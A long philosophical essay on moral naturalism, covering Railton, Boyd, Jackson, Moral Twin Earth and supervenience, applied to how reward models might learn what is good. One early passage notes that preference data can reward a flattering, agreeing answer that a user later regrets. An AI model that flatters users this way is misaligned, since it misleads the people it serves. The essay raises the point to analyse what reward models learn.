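If this theory is correct, a model that learns from what people choose starts from useful but incomplete evidence. Railton explains why it is useful by continuing Lonnie's story. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later, drawn by a familiar sign, he buys some 7-Up and starts to recover. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, though he may never learn why they help. People often come to want what is in their interest through this kind of trial and error, and a species that never did would probably have died out.

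The same process explains why the evidence is incomplete. The process works best when people make a choice repeatedly and soon feel the results, and works badly when the harm comes late or has no obvious source. A culture can also teach people to want what is bad for them. Railton thinks people commonly live normal lives without ever recognising some of their most basic interests.

A learner that aimed at Lonnie's good would therefore need more than a record of what he ordered:

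| Data | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lonnie's choice of drink | What he wants now | He doesn't know he is dehydrated |
| His choice after a doctor explains | Which wants survive new information | He may just be deferring to the doctor |
| How he feels the next day | Whether the drink helped | He might have recovered anyway |
| How similar travellers fare | Which drinks help people like him | He may differ from them in some way that matters |
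| Tests of his body | Some of the facts that make fluids good for him | They leave out his tastes and plans |

Reward models usually learn from something like the first row, since annotators often choose between two answers before anybody has acted on either. For example, a user may prefer a flattering answer that agrees with him, then regret it when he discovers that he was wrong. If his informed self would have wanted the correction, his first choice was a poor guide to what was good for him. Under this theory, we can call the choice a mistake without simply asserting that flattery is bad, and we should look for evidence in what happens after people learn the truth. A few people might turn out to be better off with the comforting answer.

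The ideal adviser is harder to study. Giving somebody information can change what we are trying to measure, as Railton points out, and complete information might change it beyond recognition. Don Loeb suggests that a person who knew everything might become depressed or go mad. David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that such a person could know what it is like to be as ignorant as the rest of us.

Railton suggests reaching full information by small steps, each of which has a fairly predictable effect. He grants that this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference. We could check that on a modest scale by giving people the same facts in different orders and comparing their final preferences. For example, we could test whether someone who hears of a friend's kindness before his betrayal ends up feeling the same as if she had heard about the betrayal first. If order often matters,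 there may be no single thing that the informed person would want.

In a later essay, *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) considers how a machine might become sensitive to morally relevant features. He doubts that engineers should program in moral principles or make machines align with the preferences of the people they meet, because children don't learn either way. Infants build models of other people's goals and beliefs from months of observation, and children of three or four will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Machines might likewise learn from working with people and from predicting how situations will turn out for everyone involved.

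Some of his evidence comes from polls of his students about runaway trolleys. About 80 per cent say that one should divert a trolley from five workers towards one, but about 75 per cent say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. To test the popular explanation that people recoil from using physical force, he asked about beckoning the man into the trolley's path from a distance, and 60 to 70 per cent still said no. He also found that 70 to 80 per cent would trust a roommate less after hearing that he had pushed the man, and the answers were almost the same for a roommate who had beckoned.

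Railton infers that the students were partly judging what kind of person would do such a thing. The polls were not controlled experiments, as he acknowledges, and the same students answered both sorts of question. But if he is right, a model trained only on verdicts about acts would miss much of what produces those verdicts. The essay is about how to detect morally relevant features, and doesn't show that the students' sense of what is relevant is correct. To show that, we would need something like the 1986 theory, under which we would ask whether distrusting people who push strangers off bridges serves everyone's interests.

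### Do moral facts explain anything?

A learner couldn't use a natural property that nobody could detect. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts face a worse problem, because we don't need them to explain anything we observe. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," the best explanation of what she sees includes a proton. Suppose instead that you turn a corner, see some youths setting fire to a cat, and think that what they are doing is wrong. Harman says we need the burning cat and your upbringing to explain your thought, but we don't need to add that the act really is wrong.

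Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we often explain things by moral facts. Hitler's evil character helps to explain what he did, and so helps to explain why we think he was evil. Sturgeon asks whether we would still have believed this if Hitler had not been evil. Since the moral supervenes on the natural, a Hitler who was not evil would have had different natural properties. He would then not have ordered what he did, and we would have thought better of him. This reasoning relies on moral beliefs that we already hold. Sturgeon thinks that is not a problem, because a physicist also has to know some physics before she can identify a trail as a proton's.

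This reply shows that moral facts *could* explain our judgements, but the test is too easy to pass. People in the community that despises left-handers could say that they call someone "unclean" because she is unclean, and that if she weren't, she would use her right hand and they would think better of her. Their explanation fits their other beliefs just as our explanation fits ours. Physics differs because its background theory has also passed tests that it might have failed.

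Railton tries to supply tests of that sort. He argues that a society that neglects a group's interests has a potential for unrest, which can show up as low morale or weakened authority even while everyone believes the society is just. The neglect, rather than the belief in justice, explains the unrest. He expects moral rules to come closest to serving everyone's interests where almost everybody can harm everybody else, as with theft and assault, and to lag where power is very unequal, as with slavery and caste. He doesn't claim that history always improves, and notes that plantation slavery appeared late and lasted for hundreds of years.

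One could accept all of this and still describe it without moral words, by saying that neglected interests lead to unrest. Railton replies that chemical valence still explains how atoms combine, even though physics explains valence. That is a good reply if injustice is the neglect of people's interests, but someone who doubts this identity will think that the neglect explains the unrest and the injustice does not. Yasenchuk goes further and concludes that the arguments of Brink and his allies don't show that moral assumptions are either relevant to such explanations or needed for them.

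The idea is still useful for assessing the people who make moral judgments. Railton says that we should question a moral intuition, however firmly we hold it, if pressure to take everyone's interests into account played no significant part in producing it. The men who voted to deny Black men suffrage were protecting a system in which Black men could exert little pressure. On his theory, that is a reason to distrust the result, and would be even if the vote had been unanimous. A learner given only the votes couldn't take this reason into account.

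### Jackson's functionalism and his argument for identity

Frank Jackson agrees that moral properties are natural, but thinks we find them by starting from the meanings of moral words. Ordinary people share many beliefs about morality, such as that killing is usually wrong, that we shouldn't do what is wrong, and that people who judge an act right are usually inclined to do it. Jackson calls this network of beliefs folk morality, and he thinks it would change with further argument and reflection. On his view, "right" names whatever property fills the role of rightness in the mature version. We learn this meaning by analysis, and natural facts determine which property fills the role. Moore's question doesn't worry him, because a correct analysis may be far from obvious.

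A learner that followed Jackson would need people's moral judgements and a record of how those judgements change under criticism, whereas one that followed Railton would study how people's lives go. A single round of votes would not be enough for either. Jackson's version also depends on where reflection would lead. If two communities would still hold different moralities after unlimited reflection, "right" might name different properties for each.

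Jackson has a separate argument that moral properties must be natural, whatever the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it in roughly these steps:

1. Take every possible wrong act and write down its natural features, calling them N₁, N₂ and so on.
2. By strong supervenience, any act with N₁ must be wrong, any act with N₂ must be wrong, and so on down the list.
3. Let N be the property of having the features in at least one entry. Necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has N.
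4. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property.
5. Therefore wrongness is N, which is a natural property because it is built from natural ones.

N is the "gruesome" list from earlier, treated as a property. Some philosophers deny that joining properties with "or" always produces another property. Being either a teaspoon or a thunderstorm doesn't seem to be a way something can be, and it isn't clear why a much longer list of unrelated entries would describe one.

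The fourth step has attracted the most discussion. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, and no figure made of straight lines could have one without the other. Yet being triangular and being trilateral seem to be different properties, since the first concerns angles and the second concerns sides. Defenders of the fourth step reply that they are one property described in two ways, but metaphysicians have not settled the matter.

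A function that marked exactly the acts with N as wrong would be right about every possible act, whether N is wrongness or a distinct property that all and only wrong acts must have. But if the two properties are distinct, we still want to know why they are necessarily connected. So to explain the link, Jackson needs both strong supervenience and the disputed claim that properties are identical if they necessarily belong to exactly the same things.

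### Whether the identity itself needs explaining

Even if moral properties are natural, the comparison with water may be misleading. *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism*, a 2006 blog post, argues against the comparison using an idea from two-dimensional semantics.

In an imagined world, the lakes contain a clear, drinkable liquid made of XYZ rather than H₂O. If we treat that world as merely possible, its lakes contain no water, because water is H₂O. But if our own lakes had turned out to contain XYZ all along, we would have said that water is XYZ. So XYZ counts as water only if we treat the imagined world as the actual one. *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* (2006) argues that "good" doesn't vary in this way, and that anything playing the role that makes things good would be good, whatever its underlying natural properties and however we treated its world.

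The next step of the argument uses a sentence that describes every natural fact about the nurse's situation and adds that stopping to help is right in those circumstances. If the sentence is true, supervenience makes it true in every possible world considered as an alternative. If "right" works the same way when we consider worlds as actual, the sentence is also true in every world considered that way. It is then true however things turn out to be, so we need no evidence about the actual world to know it. Naturalists should therefore be analytic naturalists, as Jackson is.

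Boyd and Railton can accept the first part. Health doesn't behave like water either, since we call the alien healthy, and they think that goodness, like health, can take many natural forms. But they then have to explain why we can discover what goodness is only by inquiry. They might reply that we may need experience to reach moral truths that an unlimited reasoner could work out without evidence, just as people use computers to check long calculations. Or they might deny that "right" works the same way in both cases and say that its reference depends on the actual history of its use.

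The post also credits Michael Smith with a point that seems harder to avoid. Before anyone can discover what plays the good-making role, someone has to specify that role. Chemists could discover what water was made of because they already knew which liquid to analyze. A naturalist who tells us to investigate goodness must likewise specify what to look for, and part of that specification will have to come from reflection on what we mean by "good".

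Another gap concerns how properties combine. If rightness is a complex natural property, it trivially depends on *that* property, but we also want to know why it depends on simple things like pain and consent. To explain this, naturalists have to assume that fixing the simple facts also fixes the sums, clusters and lists built from them. A brutalist might say that this is an unexplained necessity too, so naturalists are no better off.

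That seems unfair to the naturalist. If we know everyone's height, arithmetic gives us the average, and a brutalist relies on that as much as anyone. Non-naturalists accept these ordinary connections but add another, between natural properties and a moral property of a different kind.

But principles of combination don't determine *which* combination is rightness. Suppose one policy satisfies Ann's interests to degree 9 and Ben's to degree 1, while another satisfies each to degree 4. The first has the higher total (10 to 8), but the second is better for the worse-off person (4 to 1). The total and the minimum are both natural properties fixed by the same facts, and a model could learn to compute either without error. Railton favours a version of the total, but he concedes that his sketch of history is too coarse to support his view over close rivals that give some weight to distribution.

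### What the view says about the fourth premise

The fourth premise of the linking argument was that nothing explains the principle by which we infer what is good from people's choices. Railton's theory would explain it in two stages. The first is ordinary psychology: people's wants adjust to their interests through experience, so their choices are evidence of those interests. The second is an identity: rightness consists in serving everyone's interests. Neither stage requires a further law linking the natural to the moral.

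This blocks the premise only if the identity is true, and it helps a developer only if she has reason to believe it. To defend a score, she has to say which natural property goodness is and show that her data are good evidence of it. If it is the property that Railton describes, quick comparisons by people who never see the consequences are weak evidence of it, and a percentage of votes does not by itself measure anyone's interests.

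Many philosophers object that moral facts, which concern what we have reason to do, are too different from natural facts, which concern how things are, for the two to be the same. Mark Schroeder, a naturalist, answers that having a reason to do something is itself a natural fact, roughly the fact that doing it would promote something one desires. Railton also ties reasons to a person's ends, and accepts that someone with sufficiently knavish desires may have no reason to act rightly, though acting otherwise would still be wrong. Richard Joyce thinks this gives up something essential to morality.

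Railton calls his definitions reforming ones and doesn't claim to prove them. We can still ask whether an act that serves everyone's interests is right. He thinks we should judge the proposal by how well it serves the purposes for which we use the word "right" and by whether it leads to worthwhile theories. The nurse's case is encouraging on the first standard, since the stranger needed help much more than her friend needed coffee. Choosing between the total and the minimum is harder, and the theory doesn't yet determine which of the two a learner should aim at.

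## Moral Twin Earth and what moral words refer to

Boyd identifies goodness with a cluster of human goods, and he uses a theory of reference to explain why "good" refers to this cluster and not the one that slave owners enjoyed. He intends the theory to cover scientific words too. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, he says roughly that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.

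The mechanisms include rough ways of recognising easy cases, beliefs passed between people, and deference to experts. Doctors once explained health as a balance of four bodily fluids. But they could recognise a fever, they taught their pupils which patients usually recovered, and some changed their minds when treatments failed. What they said using the word "health" gradually became truer of health, so on Boyd's theory they were talking about health all along.

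People can refer to the same property while defining it differently. Suppose one person defines "good" as what God commands and another defines it as what gives pleasure. If both are responding, imperfectly, to what meets human needs, they are talking about the same property and can contradict each other. Boyd accepts that moral realists then have to show that goodness itself influences how we use "good", at least well enough for moral knowledge to grow.

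### Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published their objection to this theory in 1991. They modelled it on Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet where the lakes contain XYZ instead of H₂O and the inhabitants call XYZ "water". Most philosophers agree with Putnam that the inhabitants aren't making a mistake, because their word means something different from ours. The causal theory explains this difference well, since H₂O regulates our use of the word and XYZ regulates theirs.

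Moral Twin Earth is also almost exactly like Earth. Its people have a word that they use much as we use "good". They apply it to acts, people and institutions, usually try to do the acts they apply it to, and give it great weight in deciding how to live. Dowell (2014) points out in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that describing them as using *our* word "good" already assumes that they mean what we mean. We can avoid this assumption by calling their word "twin-good".

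The difference lies in what regulates the two words. On Earth, let us suppose, it is a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth it is a deontological one, such as following a rule that one could will everyone to follow. Take again the nurse who produces more happiness by bandaging a man who has refused her help. An Earthling says that the act is good. A visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it is not twin-good. The argument against the causal theory is then:

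1. If the causal theory is true, each people's word refers to the natural property that regulates its use among them.
2. Different natural properties regulate "good" and "twin-good".
3. So if the causal theory is true, the two words refer to different properties, and the Earthling and the visitor are not contradicting each other.
4. They are contradicting each other.
5. Therefore the causal theory is false.

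The intuition supports premise 4. Premise 1 states the theory, and premise 2 is part of the story, which only has to be possible. If the visitor had said "This isn't water" about a glass of H₂O, we would have explained the difference between the two words and stopped arguing. That kind of explanation seems to miss the point when the two are arguing over a frightened patient.

In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Levy presents the argument as an attack on the claim that natural facts constitute moral facts, as well as the claim that they are identical, though he thinks the argument fails. Brink therefore can't avoid it by holding only that natural facts constitute moral facts. Horgan and Timmons later extended the argument to Jackson's functionalism.

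Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, describes Moral Twin Earth as a threat to the claim that natural facts entail moral facts, because the moral facts would seem to differ between worlds that match in the relevant natural respects. But the causal theory doesn't imply that they differ if we stick to one language. In English, "good" names the same property whichever planet we are describing, so two identical acts are either both good or both not. The two peoples' words name different properties, much as "here" names different places when different people say it. The more serious worry is relativism. If each word names whatever property regulates its use, each people must be roughly right in its own terms, and neither can tell the other that it is wrong.

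### Whether the two peoples would converge

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that the argument overlooks part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the property influences how people use the word in a way that helps bring their beliefs about the property closer to the truth. We therefore need to know what would happen if the two peoples went on thinking about morality without bias or bad luck.

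They might converge. The Earthlings might come to take refusals more seriously, for example, or both peoples might move towards a third view. In that case their words probably referred to the same property all along, and the causal theory fits the intuition that they were disagreeing about it.

Väyrynen argues that if they don't converge, either the words play different practical roles, or one people started with too many false beliefs about goodness, or one people's methods of moral reasoning are less reliable. He thinks any of these differences makes it unclear whether the two words name the same thing, and Horgan and Timmons need that to be clear.

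He also notes that in Putnam's story nobody on Earth had ever encountered XYZ, whereas the people of Earth and Moral Twin Earth both encounter both moral properties every day, since many acts produce the most happiness and also follow an acceptable rule. Their early beliefs should therefore overlap a good deal, which makes convergence more likely than the Moral Twin Earth story suggests.

This is a fair correction to the simple version of the causal theory, but the argument about methods is less convincing. Some people settle moral questions by consulting scripture and others by estimating consequences. Most of us think that they disagree about whether euthanasia is wrong, although at least one of their methods must be unreliable. They seem to us to share a topic, despite their very different methods, mostly because of what they do with the word "wrong".

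It is also hard to say which of the two peoples is mistaken. Väyrynen says that if they diverge, at most one of them is approaching the truth about moral goodness. But each may be learning more about the property that its own word tracks. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post, asks what a naturalist could point to in either world that would make one people's moral theory the true one, given that the two worlds are otherwise alike. The post also argues that careful reflection won't necessarily lead people to agree, because there may be several coherent moral views, and which one a person reaches may depend on where she starts. To say which people's methods are reliable about goodness, we would already have to know which property goodness is.

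### Disagreement without a shared meaning

Naturalists could instead accept that the two words refer to different properties and explain the disagreement in another way. David Copp (2000) and David Merli (2002) have defended replies of this kind. The Earthling and the visitor may both be saying something true, but one is reaching for the bandage while the other holds her arm, and they can't both get their way. Similarly, two hikers who say "Let's go north" and "Let's go south" disagree about what to do, even though neither has said anything false.

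This reply fits the example well, because moral arguments usually are about what to do. It also lets naturalists keep the causal theory unchanged. But the disagreement is then no longer about whether the act is good. If a clash of plans is enough to explain why the argument matters so much, an anti-realist can ask why we need moral properties to explain moral disagreement at all. And once the two speakers understand each other's words, neither has any reason to think the other has made a mistake.

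People also disagree with their former selves. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024) applies the objection to a single person's normative thoughts. In an adaptation of the idea, a nurse moves from Earth to Moral Twin Earth and lives there for forty years, until the deontological property regulates her thoughts. She remembers bandaging the unwilling man and thinks, "I used to believe that was good, and I was wrong." On the causal theory, her earlier belief may have been true, since it was about a different property. She may be rejecting her old plans, but she also seems to be admitting an error.

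### Properties that attract reference

A third reply is that some properties are easier to refer to than others. David Lewis suggested that a word's referent depends partly on how well a property fits people's use of the word and partly on how "elite" the property is. Elite properties mark real similarities between things. Green is more elite than Goodman's grue, which is why "green" means green rather than grue. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism, because elite properties seem to attract our words.

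If some moral property were elite enough, both "good" and "twin-good" could refer to it even though the two peoples use the words differently. At least one people would then be wrong about the unwilling patient. Mark van Roojen has defended a version of this view, as have Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson. This view gives naturalists everything the intuition seems to require, including the possibility that a whole people is mistaken.

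But naturalists then have to say what makes a moral property elite. The clearest examples of elite properties come from physics, such as mass and charge, and neither producing the most happiness nor following a universal rule looks much like these. Van Roojen answers that a property can be elite relative to a discipline, so the elite properties in ethics need not be the elite properties in physics. That is reasonable for biology, where "species" is a useful category even if physicists don't use it. In ethics, though, we would need to know what the discipline is meant to explain, and the two peoples might disagree about that too.

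An elite property could also be the wrong one. Suppose the most elite property near the two peoples' usage is producing the most happiness. The visitor's people would then be mistaken every time they defended a patient's right to refuse. They might reasonably ask why their word should name something they have always refused to apply it to, and it isn't much of an answer to say that the property is more elite.

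### How much the intuition is worth

Dowell argues that we shouldn't try to accommodate the intuition at all. A theory of meaning is an empirical theory that should explain how people use a language to communicate, coordinate and collect information. Linguists test such theories against what competent speakers do and which sentences they find acceptable. But Horgan and Timmons invented the language of Moral Twin Earth, so nobody who reads about it is a competent speaker of that language.

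She thinks the comparison with Putnam's story doesn't help, because the two stories require different judgements. Putnam asks us whether XYZ is water, and we answer by using a word we know how to use. Horgan and Timmons ask whether a word in another language means the same as ours, and someone could be perfectly competent with "good" and have no idea how to answer their question.

Dowell supports this with research on how children learn words. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school, or roughly ten new words a day, and often needs to hear a word only once. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, and a sighted child by how it looks in the sea, yet each can ask for water and get it. To be competent with a word, then, a speaker seems to need only some way of picking out the right things often enough in familiar surroundings. Children also learn moral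 words early, and it would be strange if learning "wrong" required them to learn how to compare its meaning with that of a word in any possible language.

This is a strong case against treating our first reaction as decisive. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuition against a different attempt to discredit it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument that people's reactions to both planets are too unstable to support any conclusion.

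Dowell's argument is weaker against evidence from real languages. Many people grow up competent in two languages whose communities hold different moral views. If they translate a word as "wrong" because of its role in blame and apology, even where the two communities apply it to different acts, that is ordinary linguistic evidence of the sort Dowell accepts. This evidence would be less clear-cut than the thought experiment, since real communities agree about a great deal. Her reply also only removes an objection to the causal theory. It doesn't show that the theory is true of "good", though competing theories do lose the support they drew from that objection.

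### Two models trained on two planets

Philosophers devised these theories for human languages, and applying them to reward models is a further step. Suppose developers write 1,000 stories, each with two endings, and ask people on both planets which ending is better. The two peoples agree about 900 stories and disagree about 100, all of which involve somebody refusing help. The developers train one model on each set of answers, using the same method and settings. Each model learns to predict its own people's answers almost perfectly, so the models give opposite rankings for the 100 disputed stories.

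Neither model is defective as a predictor, and merging the data would not settle the matter. With equal numbers of annotators from each planet, the disputed endings would simply tie. Whether one of the models is *correct* depends on the account of reference:

| Account | What it implies about the disputed stories |
|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Each model is right about the property that its own people's word names |
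| Boyd's theory, as Väyrynen reads it | It depends on whether the two peoples would converge |
| Different meanings, practical disagreement | Both can be right, but we can follow only one |
| Privileged properties | At most one model is right, however well the other predicts |
| Dowell's view | The apparent disagreement doesn't tell us; we need to find out what each word tracks |

Of these theories, only Boyd's suggests a further experiment. The developers could let each people hear the other's arguments, correct any factual mistakes, and ask again. If the two sets of answers became more alike, that would be some evidence that the two words name one property and that at least one of the original models was wrong about it. But the experiment would have to distinguish learning from politeness, and it might have no clear result. Boyd allows that some questions about goodness have no definite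 answer, just as there may be no fact about which of two people with different ailments is healthier. Some of the 100 stories could raise such questions.

The reply about privileged properties has a parallel in machine learning. Developers often add a penalty for complexity to a learner's count of errors, so that training balances fit against simplicity, much as Lewis balances fit against eliteness. One might hope that the penalty would lead both models to the same function.

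An example with invented numbers shows why it usually wouldn't. Let H be a function that ranks endings by happiness, with a complexity of 40, and let R be one that respects refusals, with a complexity of 60. H fits all the Earthlings' answers and gets 100 of the twins' answers wrong, while R does the reverse. Suppose each model learns the function with the lowest sum of complexity and errors. The Earth model then learns H, which totals 40 against R's 160, and the twin model learns R, which totals 60 against H's 140.

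To make the twin model return H too, we would have to multiply the complexity penalty by more than five. Both models would then return the same function, but only because the larger penalty outweighed 100 answers given by the twin model's own people. With 10,000 stories and the same proportions, we would have to multiply the original penalty by more than fifty. A developer would normally call such a model a bad fit. According to reference magnetism, a word can likewise name a property even though its speakers misapply the word in one case out of ten.

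Simplicity therefore isn't a substitute for eliteness, because it influences which function a learner returns, whereas eliteness is supposed to help determine which function is correct. Simplicity also depends on how the learner represents a case. H would be simple for a network with a built-in feature for "happiness produced", while R might be simpler for one with a built-in feature for "refusal overridden". Eliteness isn't supposed to depend on anyone's choice of features. The simplest function of all gives every ending the same score, but nobody takes its simplicity as a reason to believe that all acts are equally good.

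### Whether reference needs a bridge principle of its own

A critic might suspect that a theory of reference is just another unexplained principle linking the natural to the moral. Suppose that we discovered that some natural property N regulates our use of "good" in the way that Boyd describes. We could then argue:

1. "Good" refers to the property that regulates its use.
2. N regulates its use.
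3. Therefore "good" refers to N.
4. Therefore whatever has N is good.

The conclusion is a bridge principle, but neither premise is evaluative. The first is a claim about a word, and we could test it as we test claims about "water" or "elm", by asking whether it helps to explain how people learn and use the word. The second is a claim about causes. So how moral words refer is an ordinary question about language, and a good answer would give naturalists a link that is not brute. In *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), Sayre-McCord is similarly optimistic about explaining how moral words get their meanings, although he doubts that we can give them a certain kind of definition.

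Unlike similar claims about "water", the first premise has moral consequences. It rules out the possibility that our use of "good" has been tracking something that isn't good. A reformer who thinks her whole society has the wrong values seems to be saying just that, and she doesn't seem confused. A naturalist can say that her claim is false without being a contradiction in terms, like "This is H₂O but it isn't water". This answers a related objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the causal theory makes such a reformer contradict herself. But the naturalist still has to persuade her that her claim is false, and facts about how people use a word are unlikely to do so.

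In *Explaining Supervenience* (1997), Nick Zangwill argues that Horgan and Timmons's objection turns into one about moral knowledge, where the real problems for moral realists lie. The example of the two models supports his view. If linguists proved that "good" refers to producing the most happiness and "twin-good" refers to following a universal rule, the nurse would know what both words mean and which model was right about which property. But she would still have to decide whether to bandage the man.

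Naturalists can't easily give up the causal theory, because they use it for two other purposes. They use it to answer Moore, by arguing that "good" can name a natural property without having a natural definition. They also use it to find out what goodness is, by investigating whatever regulates our use of the word. Without it, they would need another way to tell which natural property a value function ought to track.

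## Brute necessities and moral laws

Non-naturalists are moral realists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They also think that goodness isn't a natural property, and that this is why nobody has managed to say which natural property it is. Derek Parfit thought we can just tell that natural and normative facts are different sorts of thing, as we can with rivers and sonnets.

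McPherson defines non-naturalism more precisely, as the view that moral properties are not identical with, reducible to, or continuous with other properties. The last condition excludes Boyd's view, in which the cluster of human goods isn't reducible to anything simpler but is continuous with what scientists study. It also excludes the view that goodness is whatever God wills.

This view fits the feeling that someone could know every natural fact about the nurse and still have to ask what she should have done. But it makes supervenience puzzling. If the permissibility of her act is something beyond the harm she prevented and the man's consent, why couldn't another nurse do exactly the same thing and act wrongly?

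### McPherson's argument

McPherson turns the puzzle into an argument with three premises:

1. Moral properties supervene on other properties.
2. Non-naturalists must treat this as a brute necessary connection between discontinuous properties.
3. A commitment to brute necessary connections of that kind counts significantly against a view.

Non-naturalism therefore has a significant disadvantage. The argument does not apply to naturalists, who can explain the connection by identifying moral properties with natural ones, so it is narrower than Simon Blackburn's, which uses supervenience against all moral realists.

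The third premise is a more cautious version of Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. McPherson objects only to brute connections, and he allows that a theory's other merits might outweigh them. Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, uses an example from Stephanie Leary that shows why the restriction to brute connections matters. Every brick is necessarily identical to itself, although being a brick and being self-identical seem to have little to do with each other. This connection is not mysterious, because everything is identical to itself.

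Some philosophers reject the first premise because the base is hard to define. But Schroeder (2013), in *The Price of Supervenience*, points out that a single necessary connection is enough to call for an explanation. He is as sure as he is of anything that Carol Schroeder's being his mother is not a reason for him to torture her. He finds it absurd that this could have been false while every non-moral fact stayed the same. Anyone with one such moral conviction has a necessity to explain, even without a general thesis of supervenience.

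The second premise is harder to establish, since an explanation may exist even if none is obvious. McPherson defends it by examining the explanations that non-naturalists have offered. One is that supervenience is part of what we mean by moral words. He replies that we can't create necessary connections by stipulation. If he introduced the word "kats" for cats and declared it true by definition that all kats wear hats, the definition wouldn't make any cat wear a hat. Väyrynen adds that even if the meaning of "magnet" guaranteed that magnets attract iron, we would still want to know how they do it.

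Non-naturalists might instead define a moral property so that it has a natural part. Suppose that to be a reason is to play a certain justifying role and to be realised by a natural property B, such as relieving pain. Reasons would then always come with B. In the definition of a bachelor, the parts (being adult, unmarried and male) can each occur without the others. But the justifying role can combine only with B, and the definition doesn't explain why it can't combine with causing pain. McPherson calls this "bruteness revenge", because the definition explains one necessary connection by relying on another that is just as brute. Any attempt to explain the link without reducing the moral to the natural could face the same problem.

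### McFetridge and Zangwill

Brutalists accept that the connection is brute and deny that this is a problem. Zangwill attributes the simplest version of this view to Ian McFetridge, who argued in 1985 that some necessities explain others and some are basic. If explanation has to end somewhere, it can reasonably end with the necessities that connect the moral to the natural.

Zangwill thinks we can go one step further, to the nature of moral properties. On his view, property brutalism, moral properties by their nature follow natural properties across objects, times and possible worlds. If a natural property of the nurse's act is complete enough to be the basis of its permissibility, then any other act with that property is permissible too. Colours have no such structure, and Zangwill thinks there is no answer to why moral properties do, just as there is little to say about why numbers aren't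 in space.

It can seem strange that one nurse's act constrains the moral status of another's in a different hospital, or in a merely possible one. Zangwill replies that the acts don't have to influence each other, since both fall under a single connection between the natural property and the moral one. Similarly, two shops can charge the same tax rate without consulting each other because one rule applies to both.

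Zangwill also separates the question of why an act is wrong from why it is *necessarily* wrong. Suppose that breaking a promise is always wrong in itself. This, together with the general principle of supervenience, implies that it is necessarily wrong. Zangwill therefore needs only one brute fact about the nature of moral properties to explain all the particular necessities, whereas McFetridge leaves those necessities unexplained.

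This is a real gain in economy, but the explanation is thin. The claim that water is H₂O explains why there can't be water without hydrogen, and also helps explain how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. The claim that moral properties are by nature supervenient explains little besides supervenience. Zangwill can fairly say that every theory leaves something unexplained, but his opponents can still prefer a theory that takes explanation further, or one whose unexplained assumption explains more.

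### Sets, numbers and Hume's principle

Zangwill's main reply is that Hume's principle is false, so non-naturalists need not be embarrassed about violating it. He distinguishes two versions. The strong version forbids necessary connections between any things that are not identical. It is false because being scarlet is not the same as being red, yet everything scarlet must be red. The weak version forbids necessary connections only between things that are wholly distinct, and Zangwill thinks sets and numbers are counterexamples to that too.

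The nurse has a weight and a location. On the usual view of sets, the set whose only member is the nurse has neither, yet it must exist if she does and couldn't exist without her. Zangwill asks why natural and moral facts shouldn't be connected in the same way.

The example works better in one direction than the other. The set couldn't exist without the nurse because having her as its only member is what makes it that set. This explains the necessity, so McPherson's modest premise doesn't apply. Non-naturalists can't offer a similar explanation, since on their view we could know what permissibility is without knowing which acts have it. But the nature of the set doesn't explain why it must exist if she does. That requires the further principle that any object forms a set, and this principle may well be brute. The example therefore gives Zangwill a plausible case of a brute necessity that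 leads from an ordinary thing to something of a very different kind.

Numbers are a weaker comparison. Zangwill observes that 4 necessarily lies between 3 and 5, and that Platonists, who believe that numbers exist, mostly take them to be distinct objects. But these connections hold among things of one kind, whereas the moral case requires a connection between two kinds. A Platonist may also say that to be the number 4 is to have a certain place in the sequence. McPherson grants that Platonism probably involves brute necessities, but replies that mathematics is our best example of successful shared inquiry, so a drawback worth accepting there might not be worth accepting in ethics.

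Zangwill gives many other examples, including Saul Kripke's idea that a person could not have had a different origin. If the nurse could not have come from other parents, then she and her parents are distinct but necessarily connected. Examples like this make it hard to defend a blanket ban on such connections, though philosophers dispute several of them.

McPherson can answer that he never proposed a ban. Zangwill responds that the modest premise relies on the notion of "continuous" properties, which is too unclear to support an argument. He suspects that philosophers have simply picked the relations they find comfortable, such as identity, parthood and the relation of scarlet to red, and asked everyone else to explain necessities in terms of them. He sees no reason to prefer these general relations to the natures of particular kinds of thing.

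One reason is that general relations explain more. Parthood accounts for necessities about cities, tables and football teams, while the nature of moral properties accounts only for necessities about morality. If two theories are otherwise equal, the one that needs fewer special assumptions is reasonable to prefer. But this advantage is modest, and many non-naturalists don't think the theories are otherwise equal, because they believe naturalism leaves out what is distinctive about morality.

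McPherson credits David Enoch with pressing the reply that non-naturalists can accept the burden but deny that it counts much against their view. According to Zangwill, Enoch also dismisses Hume's principle as a "metaphysical dogma". McPherson thinks the reply underestimates the burden. If we allowed ourselves brute necessities whenever they were convenient, we could escape puzzles throughout metaphysics, and he doubts that many philosophers would accept that result. But he admits that it is very hard to argue about how heavy the burden is. He concludes that supervenience is a substantial objection to non-naturalism, though the view's other merits might outweigh it. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the objection is, not whether the view is coherent.

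### Laws that connect natural facts to moral facts

Some non-naturalists hope to explain the link by adding moral laws. In *What is a Moral Law?*, Rosen (2017) examines what he calls bridge-law non-naturalism, the view that a natural fact and a general moral law together ground a particular moral fact. On this view, the nurse's act is wrong in one respect because she broke a promise and there is a law that promise-breaking is wrong in that respect.

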